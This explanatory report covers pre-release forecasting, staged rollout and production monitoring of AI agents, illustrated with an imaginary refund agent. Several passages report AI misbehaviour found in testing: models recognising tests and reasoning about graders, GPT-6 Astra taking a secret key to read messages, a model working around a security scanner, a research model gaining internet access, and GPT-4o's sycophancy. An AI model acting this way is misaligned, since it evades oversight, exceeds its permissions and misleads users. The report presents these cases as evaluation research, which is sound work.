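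The last two figures represent 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the prompts could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the replays were right in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven. When faults that changed less are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The replays are probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

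For these predictions, the researchers compared replayed rates for the old and new models, so an error that affected both partly cancelled out. Comparing a replay of the new model with the old model's live rate is riskier. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those fault rates moved in the forecast direction. The other three, listed last in the table, were forecast to fall but rose.

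Replays can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later replayed older conversations with that model. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew existed.

### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users' conversations have changed since the team collected its sample. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

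forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual)

The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations and the second the effect of the environment. Suppose the forecast for a fault in the imaginary refund agent is 12 per 100,000 replies, a replay of the new version's own conversations gives 10, and the live rate is 20. The old conversations made the forecast 20% too high (12 / 10 = 1.2), while the environment halved it (10 / 20 = 0.5). Multiplying the two factors gives 0.6, which equals 12 / 20. The two errors partly cancel, so the combined ratio understates the error from the environment.

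For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay software generated replies differently from the live system. They have since corrected this mismatch, which is easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

A team can check for environmental error before release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the results with its live rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 before releasing GPT-5.5 and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. If a fault's replayed rate is only half its live rate, a low forecast for the next model is not good evidence that the fault will be rare in live use.

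Recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay. Williams and colleagues found that many fault rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release, rather than from changes in what users asked.

### Whether models recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will be too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion in GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and searched its reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safe behaviour. They also searched for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

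| Measure | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (safety tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The model could recognise the traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for live ones. The other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their live rates.

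In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas an unreleased model continues conversations that another model began. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that this can affect whether a conversation looks like a test. They had six models judge whether real coding conversations with each of the six looked like tests. Which model had written the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with a different model did not remove this effect. The effect may be small when a developer replays conversations with the next model in the same family, but it is probably larger when a company switches its agent to another developer's model.

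Newer models are also better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use, and measured how well each model told them apart. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The models were asked to make this distinction, and they would probably notice less unprompted.

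Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it had little effect on their answers. Recognising a test could also make behaviour worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may see no harm in breaking a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model often considered whether its environment was simulated while attacking systems it was not supposed to touch. The institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their task.

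When a model often suspects it is being tested, evaluators may be unable to draw a conclusion from its behaviour. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that, for this reason, declined to give any assessment of a model.

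Attempts to make artificial tests more realistic have so far helped only a little. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which one model invents a situation and plays everyone except the tested model. They showed the tested model one of these transcripts and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the artificial transcript 1% of the time. This rose to 6% after the researchers had the test-writing model revise each step using GPT-5.5's criticism, still far below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The revised tests also drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to examine.

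A team can check its tests by comparing how often the model mentions being tested during them and in live use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this comparison for another language model. Only the tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards had an unusually high rate, which the developers had expected because the model sometimes pointed out such attempts. Low rates are only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

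### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. Suppose the refund agent looked up an order in March, and the shop replays that conversation in December. The order database now shows that the customer has already received her refund. If the team connects the new version to the live payment system, the replay could pay her again.

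Williams and colleagues dealt with this problem by having a second model imitate the tools' replies. They tested it on about 120,000 transcripts in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. These came from the part of the traffic for which the researchers could recover the complete code. The simulator had four aids:

- The original transcript, so that an identical tool call could get an identical reply. This also preserved real failures, such as a lost connection.
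- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could find out what a real call would probably have returned.

Another model was then given the start of a conversation with a real and a simulated continuation, and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, but so would any simulation if the judge chose at random. The researchers tried to rule this out by improving both the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, most fault rates were also close to the real ones, which is stronger evidence that the simulation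 was useful for forecasting.

A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could build similar aids from its tool logs and a dated copy of its order records. Only the simulator should have access to live services, such as the delivery company's tracking system, and that access should be read-only. The agent under test would stay in the sandbox. The original transcript becomes less useful as soon as the new version acts differently from the old one. For example, if the old version never checked the tracking record, its transcript won't include the result of that check.

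OpenAI has since used the method before other releases. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its graders looked for serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
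| Less serious misbehaviour | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious cases, but there were so few cases in total that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The replays also gave engineers specific examples to examine. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

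Several findings make this forecast less certain. The judge chose Astra's simulated continuations as real 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the ideal. Only 0.76% of transcripts in the original traffic, which came from several models, mentioned a test, compared with 9.6% for Astra. OpenAI found a similar reduction in serious cases after it excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, but a model could suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

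Unexpected tool replies can make a model suspect that it is being tested. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. A simulator that removed every error to avoid suspicion would be less realistic.

### Rare faults and new features

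A replay can find only faults that occur in its sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have less than a 10% chance of including a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations.

Estimating how often a fault occurs takes more data than finding it. If the imaginary refund agent falsely claims to have made a refund in one of every 10,000 replies, a replay of 20,000 replies would contain about two cases, too few to tell whether a new version is better. Replaying all 200,000 replies from one week would give about 20 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 31.

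Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct for oversampling them. If the shop replayed disputes at ten times their normal frequency, each fault in a dispute would count as a tenth of a fault. The team could then measure rare faults with fewer replays, but only if it knows where they are likely to occur. Hijacked accounts and other rare dangers still need staged tests in the sandbox.

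New features are a more fundamental problem because past users could not ask for them. If the refund agent can now cancel subscriptions, the old conversations will contain almost no cancellation requests. Customers may also change how they write once they learn what the new version can do. Simulated users can supply some of the missing requests, but nobody yet knows how often real customers will make them.

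A shop releasing its first agent has no past agent conversations to replay. It could use old chats between customers and staff, cutting each one off after a customer's message and having the agent write the next reply. But customers may write differently to a person than to an agent, and the new agent would be continuing conversations in which staff wrote the earlier replies. The first small live trial would provide better conversations for forecasting the next stage. Until then, the team should treat its forecasts as rough and not rely on them to rule out a fault.

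### Privacy and forecasts from public conversations

Past conversations contain private details, so a team needs permission to reuse them and a way to remove names and account numbers. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates may not apply to those uses. Removing details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that doing so had caused some false alarms about fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecasts. If a team testing a refund agent replaced an order number in the customer's message but not in the database, the new version would appear unable to find orders.

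Outside researchers have no access to these conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one with the lower fault rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and live rates.

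Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat can therefore show roughly which faults are common, but it is too imprecise to detect a 50% increase. It also contains ordinary chat, so it provides little evidence about agents that use tools, and it may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it came from ChatGPT.

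As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the main study. Researchers outside OpenAI could run the replays on public conversations, but they could not check the forecasts without the live rates. Developers could make such checks easier by publishing their forecasts before release and the live rates afterwards, using the same graders for both and reporting the number of replies behind each figure.

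## Deciding on release and widening access step by step

The team has to decide whether to release the agent, repair it or hold it back, and how many customers should get it first. The evidence may include a pass rate from the sandbox, an over-reliance rate from the trust study, a time saving from the randomised trial and a forecast from replayed conversations. These results are in different units and may support different decisions.

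### Minimum levels and blocking faults

A weighted average of the results can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose one version of the imaginary refund agent handles 85% of requests correctly and pays the wrong person in 0.02% of conversations. Another handles 92% correctly and pays the wrong person in 0.5%. The second version would score higher on most averages, because it gains seven points on one measure and loses only about half a point on the other. In full use, it would pay the wrong person 250 times a week, compared with 10 times for the first version.

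The team can instead set a minimum level for each important measure and list the faults that block release whatever the other results are. For the refund agent, the conditions for the first live step might be:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correct handling with people playing the customers | Lower end of the 95% interval is at least 75% |
| Correct handling in each large customer group | No group is more than 10 points below the average |
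| Wrongful refusals that customers accept | At most 40% |
| Staff time per dispute | The whole 95% interval shows a saving |
| Payment to the wrong person, or disclosure of another customer's data | None in any trial |

Each condition has to specify which figure counts. In the sandbox example with simulated and human customers, the estimated success rate was 80%, with an interval from 74% to 86%. If the shop requires at least 75%, the agent passes on the estimate but not on the lower end of the interval. A team that chooses between them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that allows release.

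The list of faults that block a release should be short and include only those that cause serious harm. If an awkward greeting can block a release, people will start granting exceptions, and they may then grant one for a wrong payment.

### Who decides

One named person should make the final decision, preferably someone who did not build the agent and has no deadline that depends on it. This person writes down the results, any conditions they waived, and why they waived them. If the release goes badly, the shop can use this record to see whether the conditions were too weak or someone ignored them.

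OpenAI splits the responsibility. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The committee has used its power, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, who said in court testimony quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) that it had twice formally requested a delay of models. The details may change, because OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

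OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's path to the public into research, use by its own staff and external release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how the protections change from stage to stage. Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers intend, and classifiers are automatic filters for dangerous requests and actions.

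| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolation, with no live internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | On real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External release | With outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

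OpenAI first reviews whether a model is safe enough to leave isolation. It tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, and it replays past coding sessions. Before external release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts raised while staff used the model, and outside parties test its most capable models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards took longer than planned.

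The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends similar reviews in a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a principle called validated deployment, which requires criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent. These criteria should be stricter for agents that have more autonomy, wider abilities or more sensitive work.

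Under the principle, developers build the test environments, the company that deploys the agent sets the criteria and decides how much autonomy to grant, and outside evaluators check independently that the agent meets the criteria. Bengio and colleagues add that one-time approval is not enough, because the agent needs to be reassessed as it operates. The principle sets no numerical thresholds, so a company that adopts it still has to work out how many successful trials are enough.

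### What a clean record allows

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n approximation for samples of more than 30.

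| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 10 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

After 1,000 clean refund trials, the agent could still fail up to 150 times a week. Its true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero. But an agent that would fail 50 times a week has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials.

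Repeated attempts make a clean run more likely. If the team responds to each failed run of 1,000 with a change that doesn't help and then tries again, this agent has a 75% chance of at least one clean run in three attempts. The decision-maker therefore needs to see the failed runs too, along with evidence that each repair removed the fault that caused the failure.

The bound can also be too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials are five attempts at each of 200 tasks. If the agent always gives the same result on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the correct bound is 3/200, or up to 750 failures a week. If the tasks don't resemble live requests, the bound applies only to the test suite.

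*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report of none. If the refund agent's grader detects only half of all wrong payments, the upper bound on wrong payments doubles to 300 a week. A set of trials with no observed failures can also include very few cases of a risky kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the 3/n rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 trials were disputed charges, the failure rate on disputes could still be about 6%.

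To be 95% confident that the agent will pay the wrong person at most 10 times a week, the shop needs 15,000 trials without a wrong payment. If one trial fails, it needs nearly 24,000 in total for the same confidence. The shop can run that many conversations with simulated customers but not with volunteers, so it will still be uncertain about rare failures with real people when it launches the agent. It can limit the harm by starting with few customers.

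### Silent running, staff and invited testers

The table shows a cautious order of steps. A team can skip some of them if the agent can do little harm.

| Step | Who bears the agent's mistakes | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody | Today's requests and current records |
| Staff use | The company | Unplanned use by people who know the work |
| Invited testers | Volunteers | Reactions of people with their own money at stake |
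| Canary release | A small share of customers | Customers who did not volunteer |
| Randomised comparison | A larger share of customers | An estimate of how much better or worse the new version is |
| Full release | All customers | Rare cases and the effects of scale |

In silent running, the new agent receives the same messages as the current system, but no customer sees its replies. It can read live orders, but its payments go to a stand-in payment system. The team doesn't have to reconstruct old records, as it would to replay past conversations, and it can see whether the agent is fast enough at busy times. But customers respond to the current system's replies, so the new agent's later replies may not fit the conversation. Its first reply and its decision once all the evidence is in are easier to judge.

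Suppose the shop compares the imaginary refund agent's decisions with its staff's in 1,000 cases, and they agree in 920. An experienced employee reviews the 80 disagreements and finds that the agent was wrong in 50 and the staff in 30. The employee should also review a random sample of the agreements. If the agent and the staff made the same mistake in 2% of the 920 agreements, the agent made about 18 more errors, which a review of only the disagreements would miss.

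Staff use can uncover problems that the team did not think to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. When a limited number of employees used the model, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. In one case, it worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused staff access and turned the incidents into new evaluations.

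Staff use is itself a risk when a model can reach a company's internal systems. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period for the most capable models. A developer would file a fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for at least 10 days, which could later rise to 90. This would stop a hurried developer from cutting the tests short. But it might not have revealed the failures that OpenAI found, because they appeared when people gave the model real work. The waiting period would help more if the safety tests included long tasks of the same kind.

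Invited testers resemble ordinary customers more than a shop's own staff do. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first. For the refund agent, the shop could invite a few hundred customers, tell them they are dealing with a new system and give them a quick way to reach a person. Because these customers have real claims, the shop can see how people respond when a refusal costs them money, which it can't learn from paid participants.

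### Canary releases

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of customers for a limited time before the team decides whether to release it more widely. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, the canary is the part of the service that receives the change, and the control is the rest. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, a navigation app company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That figure concerns ordinary software, where a bad version often crashes or returns errors. An agent may pay the wrong person without triggering an error message, so the team has to check what it did.

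A canary with 1% of the shop's traffic covers 500 conversations a week. If a fault affects 0.3% of conversations, the chance that the canary includes at least one case in a week is:

1 − 0.997^500 ≈ 78%

The canary would contain an average of 1.5 cases a week, compared with 150 in full use. After two weeks, the chance of at least one case rises to 95%. But the team also has to notice a case, and if it notices only one in three, its chance of discovering the fault in the first week is 39%.

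Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for users of a software release tool, recommends using a fresh copy of the current version as the control group, starting it at the same time as the canary and giving it the same amount and type of traffic. If the shop then ships a faulty batch of lamps, disputes rise in both groups. Spinnaker also lets a team mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on that measure fails the canary regardless of its other scores.

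The software company New Relic describes a trade-off among a canary's length, its size and the number of measures. A larger canary reveals faults sooner but exposes more customers to them. Adding measures can reveal more kinds of fault but causes more false alarms. If a team watches 20 unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It's better to choose a few measures that can stop the canary and use the others to investigate.

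### Randomised comparisons

A canary can reveal a serious fault, but it is usually too small to show a modest improvement. For that, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version and compares success rates. It should assign customers rather than conversations, so that someone who comes back about the same refund gets the same version. If p is the current success rate and d is the difference to detect, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about:

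conversations per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

To detect a rise from 80% to 82%, the shop needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02², or 6,400 conversations in each group. That would take 13 weeks with 1% of traffic in each group, but less than two days with half the traffic in each. The comparison therefore has to come after the canary, when the team has enough evidence to expose more customers.

Detecting a change in rare faults takes a similar number of conversations. The shop would need about 8,000 per group to detect that wrong payments had doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%. Someone also has to judge whether each conversation succeeded. If that takes an employee three minutes, the 12,800 conversations in the first example would take 640 hours. An automatic grader can judge most of the conversations if the shop has checked the grader's errors against human judgements on both versions of the agent.

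The team should decide the number of conversations in advance. If it checks the results ten times along the way and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 19%. The team should still stop immediately if it finds a blocking fault.

Full release brings risks that don't appear in smaller steps. For example, a customer who discovers that the refund agent accepts a doctored photo may tell thousands of others, and a fault that was rare in the canary becomes common. A shop can limit its losses by widening the agent's authority separately from its traffic. At 150 wrong payments a week, lowering the limit per refund from €200 to €20 cuts the maximum weekly loss from €30,000 to €3,000. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Amazon's cloud division that recommends increasing autonomy gradually and reducing it automatically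 after a security event.

### Conditions for withdrawal

Before each step, the team writes down what would make it withdraw the new version. For the refund agent, one payment to a stranger might be enough. Other conditions need a threshold that allows for chance. If 3% of conversations normally lead to complaints, a canary release of 500 conversations produces about 15. Withdrawing the agent at 24 complaints would lead the team to reject an equally good version in about 2% of weeks, and a version that doubled the complaint rate about 89% of the time. Customers who believe a wrongful refusal was correct won't complain, so the team also needs a limit on errors in a sample that staff audit.

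The conditions should name someone who can stop the agent at any hour without asking for permission. When an OpenAI research model gained internet access in September 2026, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞. The company's systems now pause the work automatically if monitors detect such access by a research model, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A shop without an automatic stop depends on how quickly someone acts. In two and a half hours, the refund agent would handle about 750 conversations in full use, compared with seven or eight in a 1% canary.

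The team should practise withdrawing the new version before the canary starts. It has to know which version handled each conversation, who takes over unfinished ones and whether the shop will honour refunds the withdrawn version promised. Restoring the old version does not recover money the new one has paid out.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its replies were sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, but also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This was a chat model, so the harm came from what it wrote rather than from actions such as making payments.

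The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The evidence before release was mixed:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
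| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In hands-on testing, some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good scores and released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

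A larger trial might not have helped, because the trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like a model that agrees with them. Ratings had also become part of the training reward, so the trial partly measured whether the model had learned to get high ratings. The refund agent could have the same problem, since customers would probably rate a version highly if it refunded them too much.

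The rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Spreading the rollout over a week would have exposed fewer people, but with less feedback OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the problem.

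Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

A drawback of giving testers more weight is that experts may dislike a change that is harmless or even useful. A team can investigate their concerns before deciding. If a tester says that a new version of the refund agent seems too eager to agree, the team can ask for the conversations behind this impression, then write 50 tasks in which the customer is wrong and insists. Running the old and new versions on these tasks would take less than a day and show the decision-maker whether the new one gives in more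 often.

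## Measuring use, supervision and benefit in production

Once the agent is live, customers bring requests that nobody on the team thought of, and they bear the consequences of its answers. The habits of customers and staff also change over months, which tests before release can't show. Some customers of the imaginary refund agent may learn which explanations it accepts, and staff who once checked all large refunds may start approving them unread.

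Live conversations usually have no known right answer, but the shop can establish some answers by having an experienced employee check a random sample against the order and payment records. Other answers become clear later, for instance when a parcel that a customer reported as lost turns up.

Customer feedback costs less to collect but is biased. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a practitioner's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's customers are dissatisfied, and 30% of them answer a survey, compared with 5% of the others. Dissatisfied customers would then give 40% of the answers, four times their true share.

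### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues prepared the report NIST AI 800-4 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They held three workshops with more than 200 practitioners in spring 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, then sorted their findings into six categories. For each category, the table adds a possible measure for the refund agent.

| Category | Question | Measure for the refund agent | Gap or barrier in the NIST report |
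|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of audited conversations with the correct payment and explanation | Few reliable right answers to compare with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Payment-tool time-outs per 1,000 conversations | Logs are scattered across systems; costs such as staff time are easily missed |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Share of customers who give up or contact staff about the same claim | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time |
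| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Refunds paid to people using hijacked accounts | A system may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of audited refusals that break consumer law | Rules are complicated and keep changing; few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Wrongful refusals by customer group, and the total money withheld | No settled measures of benefit; incident reports can miss small harms to thousands of people |

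Human factors made up a larger share of the comments in the workshops than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the topic. Practitioners also lacked trusted standards for any of the six categories. Two companies can both say they monitor their agents while measuring entirely different things. The NIST report lists problems and expert opinions but doesn't set thresholds or identify which methods work best.

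Another gap is that each organisation sees only part of the system. The company that supplies the refund agent's model may see the tool calls but not the shop's payment ledger, and the shop may not know that the supplier has changed the model. If wrong payments increase, each may lack the record that would explain why. Sharing full transcripts would help, but they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

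### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and the provider must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

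A European Union amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself, but that article requires providers to check their systems against the postponed requirements, so in practice they have little to check before those dates. The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the same two dates for providers' obligations.

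The European Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Systems already in use on the relevant date will be exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

High-risk stand-alone uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only handles refunds probably falls outside this list. If it also decided which customers may pay in instalments, the shop would need legal advice on whether that counts as credit assessment.

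### How people use and supervise a live agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large study of agents in real use. It draws on data from late 2025 and early 2026 from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to run Claude in their own products.

| | Public API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic observes | Single tool calls and their context | Whole sessions |
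| Who uses it | Thousands of customers with many kinds of agent | Users of one product, mostly for programming |
| What the data can show | Which actions agents take and how risky they seem | How long the agent runs and when people step in |
| What the data cannot show | How actions combine into a task, or whether someone reviews the result elsewhere | How people supervise agents in other kinds of work |

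A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the increase affected a very small share of turns.

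The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. A shift in the user base can therefore be mistaken for a change in how people use the product.

Supervision differed with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, where the agent acts without asking for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

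These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they may partly reflect who kept using the product. People who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. The auto-approval data also cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

On the public API, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That percentage depends heavily on the kind of work. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and a programming agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it does anything permanent. If the imaginary refund agent makes eight tool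 calls per conversation and issues a refund in 60% of conversations, refunds alone are 7.5% of its actions.

At eight calls in each of 50,000 weekly conversations, 0.8% of calls would amount to 3,200 irreversible actions a week. A shop deciding how many staff it needs for checking should consider the number and value of these actions rather than the percentage.

### Why auto-approval is a poor measure of trust

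If trust is a belief about how well the agent will do, a product setting is only indirect evidence of it. Someone may turn on auto-approval because the work is in a sandbox and any mistake is easy to undo. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may turn it on just to avoid the prompts. Two people with the same setting can supervise very differently, since one may watch each step while the other leaves the agent unattended.

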